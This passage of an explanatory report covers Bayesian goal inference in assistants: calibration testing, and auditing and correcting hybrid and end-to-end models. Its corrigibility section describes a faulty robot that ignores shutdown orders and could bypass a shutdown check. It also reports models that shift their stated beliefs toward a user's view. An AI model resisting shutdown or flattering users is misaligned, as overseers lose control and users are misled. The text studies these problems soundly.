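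| Model's answer | Agrees with human judges | Calibrated | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.80 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.89 | No | No | Yes |

Some real models show the first row's combination of human likeness and incoherence. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reports that models' judgments often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's. CLIPS's high correlation with human judgments and the correlations in the Wavelength study measure agreement with people. They are weak evidence of calibration, because a correlation can stay high even if every probability is too extreme.

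Coherence is the easiest standard to test because the test needs no human judges or known goals. But a hybrid that calculates its posterior exactly with Bayes' rule is always coherent, however bad its speaker model is. Calibration matters most for deciding whether to act or ask a question, since that decision depends on how often the assistant will be wrong. But a calibrated listener can still be useless. If people want the key half the time, a listener that ignores every request and always answers 0.50 is perfectly calibrated.

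### Testing a hybrid on simulated requests

A programming mistake or an approximation can still keep a hybrid from calculating the posterior that its own model implies. Simulation-based calibration tests for this. The developer simulates many people with known goals, as for training an amortized listener, runs the inference program on their words and steps, and checks whether the posteriors are calibrated against the simulated goals.

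In the red key example with α = 1, the correct posterior after "red" is 0.60. A program that multiplied by the likelihood twice by mistake would return 0.69, and the test would detect the difference. The test can also show that a program discards unlikely goals too early or that an amortized listener has learned a poor approximation.

For a continuous quantity, such as how much a customer cares about price, the developer draws a true value from the prior, simulates the customer's requests, and takes 99 samples from the resulting posterior. The number of samples below the true value should be equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. If that number is close to 0 or 99 too often, the posterior is too narrow, and if it is near the middle of the range too often, the posterior is too wide.

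A program that ignores the evidence and returns the prior passes this test, so the developer also has to check that the posteriors respond to what the simulated person says. The test can't show whether the speaker model matches how real people speak, because the same model generates the requests and interprets them. If real people said "red" equally often for the key and the cup, the correct posterior would be 0.50, but the program would still pass with 0.60. The test also wouldn't include someone who wants the scissors if the scissors aren't on the list of goals.

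A developer can detect these errors only by using requests from people whose goals the developer knows. If the listener assigns a probability of 0.8 to the goal it ranks as most likely in each of 100 such requests, the standard error of the observed rate at which that goal is correct is about 4 percentage points. A sample of this size can distinguish a true rate of 80% from 60%, but not reliably from 75%.

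## Whether explicit goal inference makes an assistant easier to audit and correct

One argument for hybrids is that they make it easier to find out why an assistant fetched the wrong thing and to stop it from happening again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe CLIPS as combining words and actions in a modular way, and hope that later versions will plan their questions in a "white-box, interpretable manner". This helps only if people can read the calculation behind an action and change part of it with predictable results.

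### What an auditor can read and change

In the earlier gem example, the robot fetched the red key first although gem B, which also needs the blue key, was the most likely goal. An auditor who asks why could read the following log.

| | Gem A | Gem B | Gem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of "Can you get the red key?" | 0.0200 | 0.0071 | 0.0002 |
| Likelihood of the step towards the blue door | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
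| Posterior | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Cost of fetching the red key first | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Cost of fetching the blue key first | 11 | 8 | 5 |

Each piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the log odds, so the auditor can see how much each one contributed. The request favored gem A over gem B by 1.04 nats, and the step favored gem B by 1.10 nats, so the two almost cancel. The rest of the explanation is that starting with the blue key would save 1 unit of cost if the person wanted gem B but waste 6 if they wanted gem A.

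The auditor can also predict the effect of an edit. If the person already has gem A, its prior should be zero. The posterior for gem B then rises to 0.97. The expected costs become 9.1 for the red key and 7.9 for the blue, so the robot switches to fetching the blue key first. If instead the map was wrong, and starting with the blue key would cost only 6 when the goal is gem A, the expected costs are 7.1 for red and 7.0 for blue, and the robot again switches to blue.

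The effects of other edits are harder to work out by hand. A new value of β changes the likelihood of every action, so the auditor would have to rerun the recorded case. Trained listeners allow fewer edits, since a developer can reweight the prior but usually has to retrain the network to change how it models speakers.

### Whether the numbers cause the action

In CLIPS, the goal probabilities affect the choice of action only through the expected costs, and the program can't act on a different, unrecorded belief. The posterior is therefore a cause of the action by construction. If the posterior is wrong, the log still accurately records the faulty inference that the program used.

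This guarantee holds only if ordinary code chooses the action. In thought-tracing, a language model reads a summary of the weighted hypotheses and then answers. A probability in the prompt is text like any other, and the model's answer may not depend on it, so an auditor would have to test whether changing the probability changes the answer.

### Written reasoning as another means of audit

Many end-to-end assistants write out their reasoning in English before they answer. This reasoning is easier to read than a table of likelihoods, and it can include considerations that nobody created a variable for. But an auditor also needs to know whether the answer depended on the written reasoning.

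Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* on problems that a model had answered correctly. They changed one step of the model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Problems | Ignored the change (%) | Noticed and corrected it (%) | Reached a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
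| Exam questions | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The split between the first two columns depends heavily on the instructions the researchers gave the language model that classified the answers. The last column is much more stable. Different kinds of change don't explain the pattern, because altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a harder set of arithmetic problems.

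On easy problems, an auditor who edited one of the written steps usually wouldn't change the answer. On hard problems, edits often did change it, which helps someone who wants to correct the model but also means that the model's own mistakes carry through to the answer. Many household requests are probably easy for a current model, so its explanation of a request may have little to do with what it does next. However, the three models in the study were small and are now old, and the test doesn't show whether the written steps describe the model's internal computation.

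Even when some reasoning steps affect the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models 50 times from each point in their reasoning about mathematics problems and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, two sentences both began by raising the possibility of a mistake, but only one changed the probability of the final answer, from about 52% to 94%.

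Language models that judged the importance of reasoning steps from the text alone could beat a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score possible given measurement noise. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, and much less when it ended in a right one. This is mildly encouraging for auditors, who mostly investigate failures.

*Position* (2026) describes a more targeted test, in which an auditor changes a factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning. Suppose a model writes that a person probably wants the cup because they are holding a kettle. The auditor removes the kettle from the description and asks again. If the model still infers the cup with the same confidence, the kettle wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one. The paper adds that developers could train models to pass such tests, which might make written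 reasoning more useful for auditing than it is now.

### The opaque part of a hybrid

Hybrids also contain a language model. An auditor can see that it assigned the request a likelihood of 0.0200 given that the goal was gem A, but not why. As earlier sections showed, such likelihoods can depend on the wording of a prompt as well as on what people would say.

However, the language model has a narrow role, which in CLIPS is only to score the wording of a command. An auditor can test it separately by scoring other phrasings of the request and comparing the scores with how often people use each phrasing. If the scores are wrong, the auditor can replace the language model without changing the planner. This test locates the error without explaining it, but that is often enough to fix it.

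The reply becomes weaker as the language model does more of the inference. In LAIP, the restaurant system, code only applies Bayes' rule. An auditor can still see which hypothesis received an odd likelihood, but the language model produces every number that might need checking.

### What the abstractions leave out

A readable model can also lack a variable for what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm to make it carry cups closer to the table. The robot's model doesn't include distance from the table, so a standard learner has to attribute the push to something else. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives a similar case, in which a person pushes the robot away from herself but the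 robot has no variable for its distance from people. It may then learn something about the table that she didn't intend. An auditor could read the robot's posterior in either case, but none of the hypotheses in it would include what the person wanted.

Both papers propose that the robot estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains the person's behavior. Bobu and colleagues treat a low estimate of β as a sign that none of them explains it well, and the robot then learns little from the push. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the person still hasn't got what they wanted.

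Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the warning can fail. A robot with many hypotheses can explain almost any single push as a slightly clumsy attempt at one of them. The robot may then need many different corrections to detect that no hypothesis fits them all.

### Readable variables with hidden contents

Clearly labeled variables can carry more information than their labels suggest. The best evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which usually classify images in two stages. One network estimates concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has a red wing, and another uses those estimates to predict the species. A person can inspect the concepts and correct a wrong one, much as an auditor might correct a goal probability.

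The problem is leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the first network gives "red wing" a value of 0.93 for one and 0.97 for the other. A person reads both as "yes", but the second network can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that nobody can then read the value as the probability that the concept is present. Correcting the value to exactly 1 also erases the hidden signal, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that accuracy can fall as a result. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one partial remedy, rounding each concept to yes or no before the second network receives it.

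*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model can't reliably identify reptiles from a list that omits scales unless it gets the missing information elsewhere. The paper recommends training the model to do well after someone has corrected every concept on the list.

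People rarely correct everything, though. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird classifiers the way he recommends, with 50 concepts each, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for harmful corrections reduced this to 51.4% and cut the average size of the worst harm by 92.6%. The percentages count even tiny increases in error, so they overstate the practical danger, but they do show that a true correction can make the result worse.

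A hidden signal is useful only to a later component that has learned to decode it. The CLIPS planner isn't trained. It multiplies a probability such as 0.51 by a cost, and it can't extract anything else about the person from the third decimal place. A system that trained a network to act on goal probabilities would lose this protection.

Correcting one error in a hybrid can still make its results worse if that error was offsetting another. In the irony study, for example, replacing the double-counted prior with a uniform one made the interpretations worse, because the original prior had been compensating for a poor pragmatic step. An auditor should therefore rerun a set of recorded cases after each edit, including cases that the assistant previously got right.

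### Lists that are too long to read

Verghese and colleagues note that users can't be expected to check every concept in a concept model, which may have hundreds. Explicit goal models have the same problem. Even with four gems, CLIPS had 528 possible combinations of goal, action costs and β.

Software can shorten the list by adding up the probabilities of hypotheses that share a goal and showing only the goals that could change the action. In the gem example, an auditor can skip gem C. Its posterior is 0.01, so it would change the choice only if starting with the red key were more than 100 points worse than starting with the blue when gem C is the goal.

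A summary that ranked goals by probability alone would be risky, because an unlikely goal can matter if a mistake would have serious consequences. The log also has to include any hypotheses the program dropped to save computation.

### How many corrections it takes

Users mostly correct an assistant by talking to it, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much their corrections should change its estimate of their goal. Suppose the assistant gives a user's true goal a prior of 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. The user makes two independent corrections, each 20 times as likely if this is their goal as if it isn't. The odds become 20 to 99 and then 400 to 99, so the posterior is about 0.80.

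| Prior on the true goal | After one correction | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Corrections alone cannot change the last row. Someone has to add the goal to the list and give it a prior above zero. An auditor can also reduce the number of corrections needed in the first row. If they raise the prior from 0.01 to 0.50, one correction brings the posterior to 0.95.

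The corrections in the table are independent, but real ones may not be. Suppose the ratio of 20 to 1 allows for errors in how the microphone picks up the person's words. If the same phrase would produce the same error again, repeating the phrase adds little evidence. With a ratio of only 2 to 1 for the second correction, the posterior in the first row would reach 0.29 instead of 0.80.

Tempering, the remedy for overconfident likelihoods, also weakens corrections. With τ = 0.2, a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 shrinks to 1.8 to 1. Two corrections would then raise the probability of the true goal from 0.01 to only 0.03, and it would take eight to raise it above 0.50. A developer could avoid this by fitting a separate likelihood for explicit corrections. CLIPS would need one anyway, because its speaker model only describes actions in the plan and cannot produce a correction such as "No, not that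 one."

### When a robot has no reason to accept a correction

Researchers have studied this problem in assistance games, mathematical models in which a person and a robot pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is. Because the robot is uncertain about the reward, an instruction gives it useful information and so a reason to comply, even when the instruction is to shut down. CLIPS approximately solves a version of this game in which the person can also speak.

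*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a robot's reason to defer to a person. In its example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In one case out of ten, a sign error in the robot's program turns the −50 into 54. The faulty robot now values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says.

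In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and faces the −50 outcome. This lowers the average reward by 2.5, which is more than the other games add. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain more by carrying on.

If the programmer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown instruction, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average reward of 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can bypass the point where the instruction takes effect. Carey concludes that it would be better for safety to rely on one small module that people can verify, and that it shouldn't depend on the whole prior and reward function being right.

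The faulty robot could have a perfectly accurate posterior over what the person knows, so an auditor would have to read the rewards as well as the posterior to spot the wrong sign. An explicit model can therefore be easy to audit even when its user cannot correct it.

*Human Control* (2023) notes that these robots may also ignore instructions from a person who doesn't act very rationally. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticizes the approach more broadly because the robot is uncertain about which utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) describes the person's values, but always assumes that one does.

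Even a robot with the right goals and costs can be hard to correct through actions. In the block-building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes, and two blocks already stand in a stack. The person's shape needs the next block beside the stack. The other shape needs one block beside it and one on top, in either order. If the person places a block beside the stack, a robot using standard inverse planning reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have done so half the time. The move is therefore only two-to-one evidence, however rational the person is. If b is the robot's prior on the person's shape, the posterior can't exceed

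$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below 0.50 whenever b is below one third. In that case, the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person starts with the block on top, the robot puts one at the side and again completes the wrong shape. So once the robot gives the wrong shape a probability above two thirds, none of the person's moves can stop the robot from building it.

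Interpreting actions pragmatically, as described earlier, removes this limit. Speech can also remove it, as long as the robot's speaker model assigns a sensible likelihood to "No, the other shape."

### The case for end-to-end models

An end-to-end assistant has no fixed list of goals. A person can tell it, "No, I wanted the scissors, and please stop bringing me keys," and it can respond even though nobody listed scissors as a goal or wrote a rule about keys. The person doesn't have to know which variables exist. Few users of an explicit goal-inference system would think to ask for a lower prior on gem A.

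The effect of such a correction is harder to predict. The model might stop bringing keys for only one turn, or refuse to fetch a key that the person later needs. *BASIL* found that models often shift their stated beliefs towards a user's opinion, so the model might also accept a false correction. A developer can look for these problems only by testing many conversations, because there is no entry for "keys" to inspect.

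A hybrid can have some of this flexibility. A language model could turn the complaint into a proposed edit, such as adding the scissors with a prior of 0.05. The program could then show how the edit would change the posterior and the next action. The edit might not match the complaint, but a person can check one short edit more easily than a whole network.

### Listeners that keep an inspectable record

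Some recent work gives the listener a record that people can read. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) uses recordings of a game in which one person describes abstract silhouettes and another identifies them. Over several rounds, players settle on short names such as "ice skater". The listener program sorts pairs of names and silhouettes into three sets: agreed, under negotiation and ruled out. For each description, it searches the web for images, compares them with the 12 silhouettes and updates the sets.

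After a single description, the program ranked the right silhouette in its top five 83.56% of the time, compared with 42% for guessing. It ranked the right silhouette first 41.66% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for people. Bingham suggests that a human partner could examine, challenge or change the sets. Nobody did so in the study, since the program only processed recorded messages and couldn't ask questions.

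The sets of candidate silhouettes are simpler to read than a posterior, but one bad comparison can remove the right silhouette for good, much as a prior of zero would. This is because each new description keeps only the candidates that also matched the earlier ones. The sets also don't show why a silhouette matched. An image search may return the silhouette itself, which would give a right answer for the wrong reason, so Bingham also reports a stricter test that excludes such images.

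In *TRACE* (2026), Bingham compares the same image-matching method with six models that match images to text. The method was about as accurate as the best model, which chose correctly 39% of the time, and significantly more accurate than the other five. A readable method needn't be less accurate on this task, although only Bingham's method could search the web. All the systems were far less accurate than people, and none of the six models was a general-purpose assistant.

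None of the studies described here had people audit or correct both a hybrid and an end-to-end assistant on the same task. Participants in the CLIPS experiment did not see a posterior or try to change one. Bobu and colleagues ran a user study in which people physically corrected a robot arm, but it tested a learning method within an explicit model.

A direct comparison would use the same language model in an assistant that infers goals explicitly and one that doesn't, and plant known faults in both, such as a missing goal, a penalty with the wrong sign or a misleading phrase in the prompt. One group of people would try to find the faults from the log or the written reasoning. Another group would try to correct the assistant so that it gave the right help. The researchers would count how many corrections they needed and how many other requests the assistant got wrong as a result.
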